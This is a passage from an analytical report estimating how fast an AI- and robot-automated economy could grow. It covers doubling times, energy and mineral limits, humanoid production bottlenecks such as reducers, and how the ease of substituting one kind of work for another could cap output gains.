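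The table shows how the doubling time changes as he makes the calculation more realistic. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Doubling time at today's working hours (years) | Doubling time with plants running around the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
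| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder's article also gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which roughly matches the right-hand column before the allowances for mining and delays.

The last row corresponds to growth of 26% a year at today's working hours and 38% if work continues around the clock. Only the second rate exceeds Tom Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. The comparison is loose because Binder measures physical output, while Davidson's threshold refers to GDP. Either rate would still be many times faster than growth today.

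Construction delays matter because an unfinished factory ties up steel and machines that could have been producing more machines. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple version for one industry. If new equipment takes $L$ years to enter service, the equipment that starts work today came from a smaller economy, so

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

With $a$ at 0.7 and everything reinvested, a six-month delay raises the doubling time from 1 year to 1.3 years, and a two-year delay raises it to 2 years. Binder counts the average delay as half the construction time, since the last materials arrive just before a factory opens. For the table, he uses delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which implies that buildings take about a year to construct. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days.

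The result isn't specific to American industry. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries and got doubling times from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany, leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable.

### What Binder assumes

The most important assumption is that AI can already do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems are not close to this. He argues that capable robots would soon follow such AI because the hardware is already good enough. People have used remote-controlled machines for decades to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, so in his view AI only has to replace the operator.

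Language models' progress with robot arms in the autumn of 2026 partly supports this argument, but the models were still worst at pouring and inserting, which depend least on the kind of reasoning an office job requires. AI that could do an engineer's desk work might still need a lot of practice before it could wire a machine. Binder also thinks that a few tasks only people can do would limit growth very little at first, because workers freed from other tasks could take them on. Jones and Tonetti, however, argue that such tasks constrain output even when machines do most of the others.

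Slow robots would limit growth much less than incapable ones. Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000 and, by working day and night, does the work of about four full-time employees. When he makes robots and computing ten times more expensive, the doubling time at today's working hours rises only from 1.2 years to 2.1. A robot that works at a tenth of human speed is roughly equivalent to one that costs ten times as much. Robots as slow as many of those in Epoch AI's February assessment could therefore sustain very fast growth if they could do all the work without help.

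The data might be weak on advanced computer chips. In comments on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of the first part of the series, a reader suggested that chip production could be the main bottleneck because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he hadn't investigated in detail and that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector. The worry seems reasonable, because the official equipment figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives a chip factory the average equipment needs of electronics makers in general.

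Today's economy also produces the wrong mix of goods for such growth. In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from today's 5% or so of output to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%, while robots account for only 1.4%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly the United States could shift to this mix without reducing anyone's consumption. He tracks energy, the slowest of the essential industries to expand. If the country invests half of its output and new equipment takes six months to enter service, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. These figures start from the day machines can do all the work, so they exclude the time needed to develop them.

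### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, physical output grows at an accelerating rate once robots can build more robots and factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 account for Forethought covers a longer period than Binder's, from before robots can replace manual workers to the limits of physics. They describe it as a rough research note, and it mixes measurements with a good deal of conjecture.

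| Step | Estimate | What researchers have measured | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | About 10 times today's physical output | How much the best workers and firms outproduce the average | AI can bring everyone up to that level, and office workers move into manual jobs |
| Robots run the factories | The number of robots doubles about once a year at first | The output and equipment of US manufacturers, and the price of humanoids | AI can control robots as well as the best workers, and builders can put up factories fast enough |
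| Robots get cheaper with experience | The growth rate doubles after every 1 to 5 doublings in the number of robots | How costs fell in other industries as production rose | Robots follow the same pattern for many doublings |
| Nanotechnology | Doubling times of days or weeks | How fast fruit flies and rats multiply | Tiny machines can copy themselves and also build everything an economy needs |

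In the first stage, AI might watch a worker through a phone camera and give advice through an earpiece. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive, that better management would triple output, and that displaced office workers could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives a 12-fold increase in output, which they round to 10-fold.

The tripling looks too high because it relies on top firms being about three times as productive as the average. Some of that advantage must come from location, market position or better products, which an AI manager couldn't give to every firm. Binder's third part uses US statistics showing that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He assumes AI could close only a third of that gap.

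For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar compare the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturers produced in 2022 with their $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. The ratio suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. They shorten this estimate to a year or less because robots can work at night and AI would manage production better. They also calculate that a $100,000 humanoid doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but they lengthen this to a year or two to allow for building the factories. At one point they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Binder's figures are more detailed but similar, which is unsurprising because he suggested the first method to them.

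If robots became cheaper with experience, growth would speed up. Suppose the number of robots takes one year to double at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years, there are 512 times as many robots as at the start.

It is hard to know how far this pattern would continue. Davidson and Hadshar extended it until humanoids used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough to power 100 trillion of them. The doubling time fell to a few days with slow learning and to less than a second with the fastest learning they considered. The second result is physically absurd, which suggests that the method is of little use for predicting the last stages of growth.

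Their comparison with animals is meant as a rough limit for the third stage. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss weekly doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that evolution can't build infrastructure that would speed up later growth if doing so is a large short-term disadvantage, so engineers might have options that evolution lacked. But fruit flies produce only more fruit flies, and nobody has shown that a machine could multiply that fast while also producing other goods, such as tractors.

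### What automated research would add

Binder assumes that nobody invents anything. If AI also took over research, machines would keep getting better at making machines, and growth would accelerate. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically in almost any standard model, but automating research alone may not be.

Research alone falls short because ideas get harder to find. Let $r$ be the long-run percentage improvement in technology from each 1% increase in research effort. If only people do research, effort grows with the population, at a rate $n$, so technology improves at $rn$. If machines do the research, effort also grows as better technology makes the economy richer and able to afford more machines. The rate of improvement $g_A$ then satisfies

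$$g_A = r\,(g_A + n), \qquad \text{so} \qquad g_A = \frac{r\,n}{1-r}$$

One estimate for the US economy puts $r$ at about a third. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run rate of technical progress from 0.33% a year to 0.5%, though there could be a burst of faster progress first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

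If $r$ is 1 or more, the formula no longer gives a steady rate and growth keeps accelerating. Some estimates for software are above 1, and one for computer chips is about 5. The economy's growth rate therefore depends heavily on whether faster progress in computing would carry over to steel and construction.

If machines do both the research and the production, the standard model gives hyperbolic growth for any positive $r$. The growth rate then rises so quickly that output would become infinite on a particular date. Real output can't become infinite, so the model must fail before then.

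*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which economic activity produces data, and data let machines take over more tasks. Accumulating either data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but accumulating both can produce runaway growth. The model is relevant to robots because their developers are short of training data. A fleet of working robots could start such a cycle, but only if recordings of one task help robots learn others.

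In 2025, Trammell and Korinek reported that US growth was not rising and that the supply chains for robots and computers showed little sign of growth driven by machines making machines.

### Minerals and land

A common objection is that a growing economy would run out of raw materials. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, however much it reduces the price of software.

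Copper is probably the most serious constraint among the metals that industry uses in bulk. Mined ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today, so miners have to move more rock for each tonne of copper. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that each tonne would take 1.4 times as much mining equipment if the economy doubled, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. But mining is a small part of the economy, so his estimate of the maximum growth rate would fall only from 78.8% to 78.0% if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much equipment. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring, although the cables would be thicker.

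This reply is strong for the first few doublings. But when the economy was around ten times its current size, miners would be approaching ore with about 0.1% copper. Below that level, most of the metal is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every two years would reach that size in under seven years.

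In an online discussion of Forethought's note, one defender argued that raw materials have never held back growth before, and that sceptics should explain why faster growth would be different. One explanation is that past growth was slow enough that people had decades to find new deposits and substitutes. Robots could speed up the digging, but probably not every step of finding ore and designing products that need less of it.

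Land is harder to replace. Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which machines can replace workers but not land. If a share $\alpha$ of income goes to things that factories can reproduce, and technology improves at $g_A$ a year, long-run growth is

$$g = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

Today capital's share, $\alpha$, is about a third, so technical progress of 1% a year would give growth of 1.5%. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income. If everything else were reproducible, $\alpha$ would be 95% and the same technical progress would give growth of 20% a year. Without technical progress, growth would eventually stop, so Binder's frozen technology could sustain several doublings but not endless ones. If people found no good substitutes for land and minerals, these could also come to take more than 5% of income and hold back the rest of the economy.

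### Energy

Oil would run short sooner than metals. People have burned about half of the recoverable oil, and roughly 1.5 trillion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building five times today's capital stock would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion barrels. Coal could supply far more growth, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need more equipment for each unit of energy. With plants running around the clock, it would double in about 1.4 years on nuclear power. On solar power with four hours of battery storage, it would double in 1.9 years at 2023 costs and 1.5 years at the costs projected for 2030. These figures leave out construction delays and consumption. Binder also agreed with a reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the real doubling time with solar would be longer. If people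 also consumed half the output, an economy on solar power at 2023 costs would take at least 3.7 years to double, growing by at most about 20% a year.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about how much faster energy production could grow with better technology. An energy source can't expand faster than it can generate as much energy as was used to build it. In the 2017 tables, this takes 1.6 years for a power industry based on solar panels. But much of the material in a panel is there to make it last for decades, which matters little in an economy that doubles every few months. Binder therefore designs a system that uses a thin plastic solar film that lasts one year and batteries made mostly of iron ore. He calculates that, with 1,000 km of power lines, the system could double in about 16 days.

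That figure is much less certain than the one-year estimate. Nobody has built such a system, Binder used an AI model to help design it, and engineers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only a few hundred hours. He also notes that robots and chips have much longer supply chains and might limit growth more than energy does.

Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches Earth's surface. If energy use doubled every year, it would match that rate in just over 12 years. Solar panels would be competing with farms and forests for land long before then.

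### Who would want so many goods?

A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* asked who would be buying a car every other day. In the short run, demand would not run out. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But that is only three or four doublings. After that, growth would depend on people wanting much more than wealthy Americans have now, or on governments and companies wanting machines for their own purposes.

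Another commenter gave an answer of the second kind, comparing the economy to automated factories on an alien planet, which can expand whether or not the native animals want their products. Arms races could also absorb any amount of output. The first reader thought these scenarios were too specific to describe how an economy would normally develop, which seems right if ordinary people still control what the machines make. Limited demand is therefore a weak objection to the first tenfold increase, but a stronger one to the next hundredfold.

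People would also have to reinvest enough. In the standard economic model of saving, a planner who weighs present against future consumption chooses

$$g = \frac{g_{max} - \rho}{\eta}$$

where $g_{max}$ is the maximum growth rate, $\rho$ measures how heavily people discount the future, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Economists in one survey gave an average of 1.35 for $\eta$. If $g_{max}$ is 59%, Binder's figure with delays and plants running around the clock, and $\rho$ is 5%, the economy doubles in 1.7 years. If people feared a catastrophe and discounted the future by 30% a year, it would take 3.2 years.

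Building the robots would also require savings to invest. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes machines that can physically reproduce themselves from an economy in which income from machines can pay for further automation. If robots displaced workers who would otherwise have saved, there might be less money to invest, but most income would eventually go to the owners of machines, who tend to save more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that high returns would attract outside investors early on, so the number of robots could grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow.

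### Could governments stop it?

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one, because a country that refused robots would fall behind one that allowed them. If two equal economies could each grow at 80% a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large as the second after two years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race.

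Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this argument in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and someone who reposted the interview commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair criticism where politics is concerned, since an input-output table can't be used to predict whether a town will allow a smelter. Metal production and construction would have to take up a much larger share of the economy, and neighbours often oppose new smelters and large building projects. In his faster estimates, in which output doubles every four to eight months, Binder assumes that permits take no time.

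Slow permits alone would probably not stop rapid growth. In the one-industry formula, the economy would still double every 2.7 years even with a four-year wait before new equipment could start work. Governments would slow growth more by limiting the number of robots or banning factories from operating without people. Binder is probably right that one country acting alone could not hold back the rest for long. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the governments that control those companies might be able to delay everyone else for some years if they agreed to.

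## How quickly could enough robots be built?

If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could probably be making between 1.5 million and 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Even 10 million a year, working at human speed, would add less than 1% a year to the world's labour. The economy would probably not change visibly until several years after the first capable robots appeared, unless the robots greatly sped up their own production.

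### Production in 2025 and 2026

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of each type the world makes. They also wrote Epoch AI's February assessment of robots' skills.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
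| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

If these trends continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure, because humanoid production started from a tiny base and most buyers so far have wanted them for research or marketing. The quadruped trend is more reliable because customers use those robots for inspection and security. Growth in robotic arms is much slower. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* forecasts that factories will install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would take ten years to double.

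Humanoid production kept growing fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same total for 2025 as Denain and Rivière. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which means a doubling time of about seven months.

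Other counts differ considerably. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 humanoids for the first half of 2026. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report that puts the figure above 40,000 for China alone. By Counterpoint's count, over 60% of the humanoids went to entertainment, research and data collection, and 18%, or about 4,000, went to factories and warehouses.

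### Tanks, rubber and drones

To estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier jumps in demand, mostly in wartime. They compared how much output multiplied each year before and after each jump.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
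| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They took 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. If output multiplies by $m$ each year and a shock raises that multiple by a factor $k$, the doubling time in months becomes

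$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln(k\,m)}$$

Quadruped robot production now multiplies by about 2.3 a year. A shock in this range would cut its doubling time from 10 months to between 5 and 7 months, close to the 5 to 8 months that Denain and Rivière give.

For humanoids, they assumed that production growth would slow to a doubling every nine months and that output would reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock arrives. This still looks about right, because production in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months would take that to roughly 230,000 by the end of 2027. Three years of growth at wartime rates would then raise production to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

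Robot production could grow faster or slower than production did in the wartime cases. Robots that can replace workers might attract far more money than tanks did, but a government at war can order a car company to stop making cars.

### Time to build a factory

Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could open in six to nine months if money were not a constraint, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an old one is quicker there. For example, Ford needed eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

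Denain and Rivière based their estimate of how many factories would be needed on the one where Agility makes its Digit robots. That factory has 70,000 square feet of floor space and currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. Denain and Rivière assumed it would reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

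They estimate that 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them may be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its factory, and at the same ratio of staff to floor space, these factories would need nearly 800,000 workers, although larger factories should need fewer people per robot. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people during construction.

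### Gears for the joints

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a gearbox that trades speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and precision reducers are the parts that would run short first. If the world makes $S_i$ of part $i$ each year and every robot needs $n_i$, production can't exceed

$$\min_i \frac{S_i}{n_i}$$

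At current output, the supply of reducers limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation needs six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so both types set the same limit. The real limit is lower because industrial arms and other products also need reducers. If humanoid production doubled every nine months from its level in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach 500,000 a year in late 2028.

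Torque sensors and servo motors would also run short at larger volumes. The current supply of torque sensors would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors for about 4.5 million. Making 10 million a year would take 20 times the current supply of planetary reducers, eight times the supply of torque sensors and about twice the supply of servo motors. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

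Production of reducers is easier to scale up than production of computer chips, since reducers don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and they think a demand shock could raise it 10 to 30 times. Chinese firms are doing much of the expansion. 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026) reports that Harmonic Drive, the Japanese leader in strain wave gears (a compact type of reducer), has capacity for 3.47 million gears in 2026, and that its Chinese rival Leaderdrive is building capacity for another million. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Shanghai company EYOU sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expects to sell over a million in 2026. At 20 to 40 joints per robot, a million joints is enough for only 25,000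 to 50,000 humanoids.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. They point out that warehouses and light manufacturing often don't need such hands. They also note that Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers, but not reliably enough to settle whether cheap hands would be adequate.

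### Production at the end of 2030

Given the limits on both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière think humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million if reducer production expands aggressively and factories open on schedule. Exceeding 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Quadrupeds need fewer small reducers, so their production could reach 8 to 15 million a year. Drone production could reach 100 to 200 million a year, since Ukraine's manufacturers passed 2 million a year after starting in small workshops.

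Market researchers, who don't assume a sudden jump in ability, expect much less. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Fortune (2026) reports that another firm, Omdia, thinks annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) suggests a far higher number. He estimates that manufacturers could reach a billion robots a year within about five years, mainly by converting car factories, which already handle comparable amounts of material. He assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, so a robot that costs $100,000 when the world makes 10,000 a year would cost about $11,000 at 10 million a year. He notes that the drop per doubling has ranged from 5% to 40% in other industries, and at 5% the robot would still cost $60,000.

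The quantity of material is a weak basis for Todd's estimate, because robots also need precision gears, which a car factory's steel and floor space don't provide. A billion humanoids of the kind Denain and Rivière describe would need 2,000 times the present supply of planetary reducers, a type of gearbox. Todd also expects advanced AI and the first robots to speed up factory construction, and his figure is hard to believe without that speedup.

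### Ten million robots as workers

UN News (2026) reports a projection from the International Labour Organization (ILO) that 186 million people will be unemployed in 2026, or 4.9% of the labour force. That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have work. They worked an average of 43.9 hours a week before the pandemic, according to ILO figures in The Star's *Half the world’s workforce works too much or too little* (2023). A robot that works 20 hours a day, every day, works 140 hours a week. If $N$ robots work at a speed $s$ relative to a person, they do the work of

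$$W = N \times \frac{140}{43.9} \times s$$

people. The table applies this to 10 million robots, at human speed and at the slower speeds that Epoch AI found in February.

| Speed relative to a person | Workers per robot | Workers replaced by 10 million robots | Share of the world's employed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 3.2 | 32 million | 0.9% |
| One-third | 1.1 | 11 million | 0.3% |
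| One-fifth | 0.6 | 6 million | 0.2% |
| One-tenth | 0.3 | 3 million | 0.1% |

These figures are generous, since they assume that the robots never break down, fail or sit idle. If labour also earns 60% of income and the people the robots replace find equally productive work, a year's production of 10 million robots at human speed would add about 0.5% to world output. If factories made that many additional robots every year, growth would rise by half a percentage point. That is somewhat more than steam contributed in Britain in its best decades, but it would leave growth far below 30%. At a tenth of human speed, the gain would be about 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from noise in the statistics.

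Factories would also have to replace old robots. If each robot lasts five years and factories make 10 million a year, the total would stop growing at 50 million. At human speed, those robots could do the work of 160 million people, or 4.4% of those now employed.

### Years between capability and impact

Suppose robots pass a capability threshold at the end of 2027. Humanoid production grows at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at that point to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, and doubles every year after that. Factories would have made only about 7.5 million robots by the end of 2030, and most of the robots would be very new. The table ignores wear and shows when the robots' work would equal various shares of the work employed people do today.

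| Share of today's work | Robots at human speed | Robots at one-fifth of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2031 | 2033 |
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2036 | 2038 |

The last row is very speculative, because factories would have to make more than 300 million robots a year by 2036. The first two rows alone show how much a date depends on the threshold. If AI could also do most desk work by the end of 2027, a forecaster who used Karnofsky's description about jobs could say that transformative AI had arrived that year. Another forecaster who expected the same events, but was waiting for robots to do a tenth of the world's work, would say 2034 or later. When production doubles every year, robots that work five times slower delay each milestone by only a little over two years.

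In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee, Lee suggested that within ten years AI might have the cognitive abilities to sustain itself without people but lack enough bodies to do it. The counter-argument was that robot production is already growing, so whether AI would have enough bodies depends on how many it would need.

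### Robots that build robots, and robots that already exist

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories throughout. They mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots, though they expect this would shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production. Estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year are based on this process. Replacing assembly-line workers with robots would probably not speed up production much at first, because Denain and Rivière don't expect a shortage of those workers. Robots would raise output more if they could speed up factory construction or the production of reducers.

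The estimate also covers only new machines, although better software could give existing robots new skills, as Isola has argued. If all 5 million industrial robots now operating could do useful new work at human speed for 20 hours a day, they would match about 16 million people, or half of what 10 million new humanoids could do. The actual gain would be smaller because most of these robots are already in use and fixed in place, but their owners would not have to wait for new factories to be built.

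## What if some tasks still need people?

Output could still grow many times over if people had to do only a small share of tasks, as long as displaced workers could move to those tasks. If machines could do only half of all tasks, output would probably rise fourfold at most. Explosive growth therefore probably requires both capable robots and AI that can do most desk work, though software alone might meet some of the lower thresholds for "transformative".

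### Unlimited architects

Suppose an economy has two kinds of work, desk work and physical work, and half its people do each. Its output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/x + 0.5/y}$$

where $x$ is the amount of desk work and $y$ the amount of physical work. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. If software makes desk work ten times as plentiful, output rises to 1.82. If desk work becomes unlimited, output rises to 2 and stops there. A country with unlimited free architects might waste fewer bricks, but it would still be short of builders.

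The example so far leaves the former desk workers, half the population, without work. If they all take physical jobs and do them as well as the people already there, $y$ doubles and output reaches 4.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* has a similar example, in which AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction. The economy might only double, because an essay is a poor substitute for a building. If the writers don't become builders, the formula above gives 1.98 when $x$ is 100.

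### How easily one kind of work replaces another

The ceiling in these examples comes from an assumption about the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily people use more of one thing in place of another when its relative price falls. If desk work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, and firms use 0.5% more of it relative to physical work in response, the elasticity is 0.5, which is the value used in the formula above.

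When the elasticity is below 1, whatever becomes cheap takes up a shrinking share of spending, so making it even cheaper adds less and less. Farming, the usual example, once accounted for most output but is now only 1–2% of it in the United States. When the elasticity is above 1, the cheaper thing takes up a growing share, as textiles did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

Suppose people do all the work at first, and machines then do a share $m$ of it in unlimited amounts. If $\sigma$ is below 1 and the displaced workers stay idle, output is multiplied by

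$$\left(\frac{1}{1-m}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

If they all move to the remaining tasks, the exponent becomes $1/(1-\sigma)$. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling in either case.

| Share of tasks machines do | Elasticity 0.3, workers idle | Elasticity 0.3, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers idle | Elasticity 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2 times | 4 times |
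| 80% | 2 times | 10 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. In their model, it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, which most studies put between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, as expected if the elasticity between tasks is below 1.

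Better AI would not necessarily raise the elasticity in Jones and Tonetti's model, which measures how well more of one task makes up for too little of another. A hospital with perfect bookkeeping, for example, still needs somebody to turn the patients. Trammell and Korinek consider the central question to be whether AI will make machines a close enough substitute for workers to drive growth without them, whereas Jones and Tonetti already assume that a machine can completely replace a person within a task.

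### Desk work without robots

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work*, Matthew Barnett asked what would happen if AI could do everything people can do from home with a computer. He had the language model GPT-4o label the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it classed 34% of the tasks as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had previously estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of wages. Barnett suspects that the estimates differ partly because people accepted lower standards for remote services during the pandemic.

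Barnett then multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that about half of the displaced people moved to other work. The US economy roughly doubled with an elasticity of 0.5 and grew more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. Spread over a decade, that growth averages about 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second. He considers the higher figure more likely.

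Barnett's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers began working remotely, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working altogether. He concluded that remote work can easily replace in-person work.

The evidence is weak for that purpose. An accountant who works from her kitchen is still doing accounts, which shows that accounting doesn't need an office but not that more accounting could make up for fewer nurses. Barnett acknowledges that the pandemic figures could reflect a large amount of remote work rather than how easily it substitutes for other work, though he argues that automation would have a large effect either way. A reply, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, adds that the tasks that moved online were those best suited to it, and that government spending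 held up output.

The reply also shows how the elasticity could start high and then fall sharply. Suppose an economy has accounting firms and bricklaying firms. Neither can easily substitute remote work for in-person work, but customers readily switch between the two services. When remote work becomes cheap, customers buy more accounting, so the economy as a whole looks very flexible. Eventually most of the remaining cost is the in-person work that even accounting firms need, and additional remote workers add almost nothing to output. In one version, the elasticity starts just above 10, but output levels off at about 2.3 times its original size.

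Jones and Tonetti get a much smaller gain. They assume that half of workers' pay, or a third of GDP, goes to cognitive work, and that AI can do an infinite amount of it. With an elasticity of 0.3 and the output of all other tasks held fixed, they calculate that GDP rises by 18%. If the displaced workers all moved to the remaining jobs and were equally productive there, with the same stock of machines, their formula would give a gain of about 48%.

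The estimates for much the same event range from 18% to more than tenfold. The lower half of that range seems more plausible, because nothing in the pandemic resembled a thousandfold increase in desk work. A doubling within ten years, or growth of about 7% a year, would still be extraordinary. That rate is in the range corresponding to Brynjolfsson and his colleagues' threshold for TFP growth, so AI could perhaps be transformative by that standard without robots. It would fall far short of 30% a year, and the boost would end once the remaining physical work limited the rest of the economy.

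### Robots without desk work

The two-task formula gives the same answer if robots do unlimited physical work and people do all the thinking. Output doubles, or quadruples if every former manual worker becomes equally good at a desk job. Quadrupling is harder here than in the reverse case, since a roofer would need years of study to become a structural engineer.

Even with unlimited free bricklayers, somebody would still have to design the house, agree a price with the buyer and work out why the basement floods. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

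Physical work does differ from desk work in one important way, because robots can make more machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines reproduce without people, but consumer goods still need labour. If the elasticity between machines and labour in making those goods is exactly 1, consumption grows at

$$g_C = \alpha\, g_K$$

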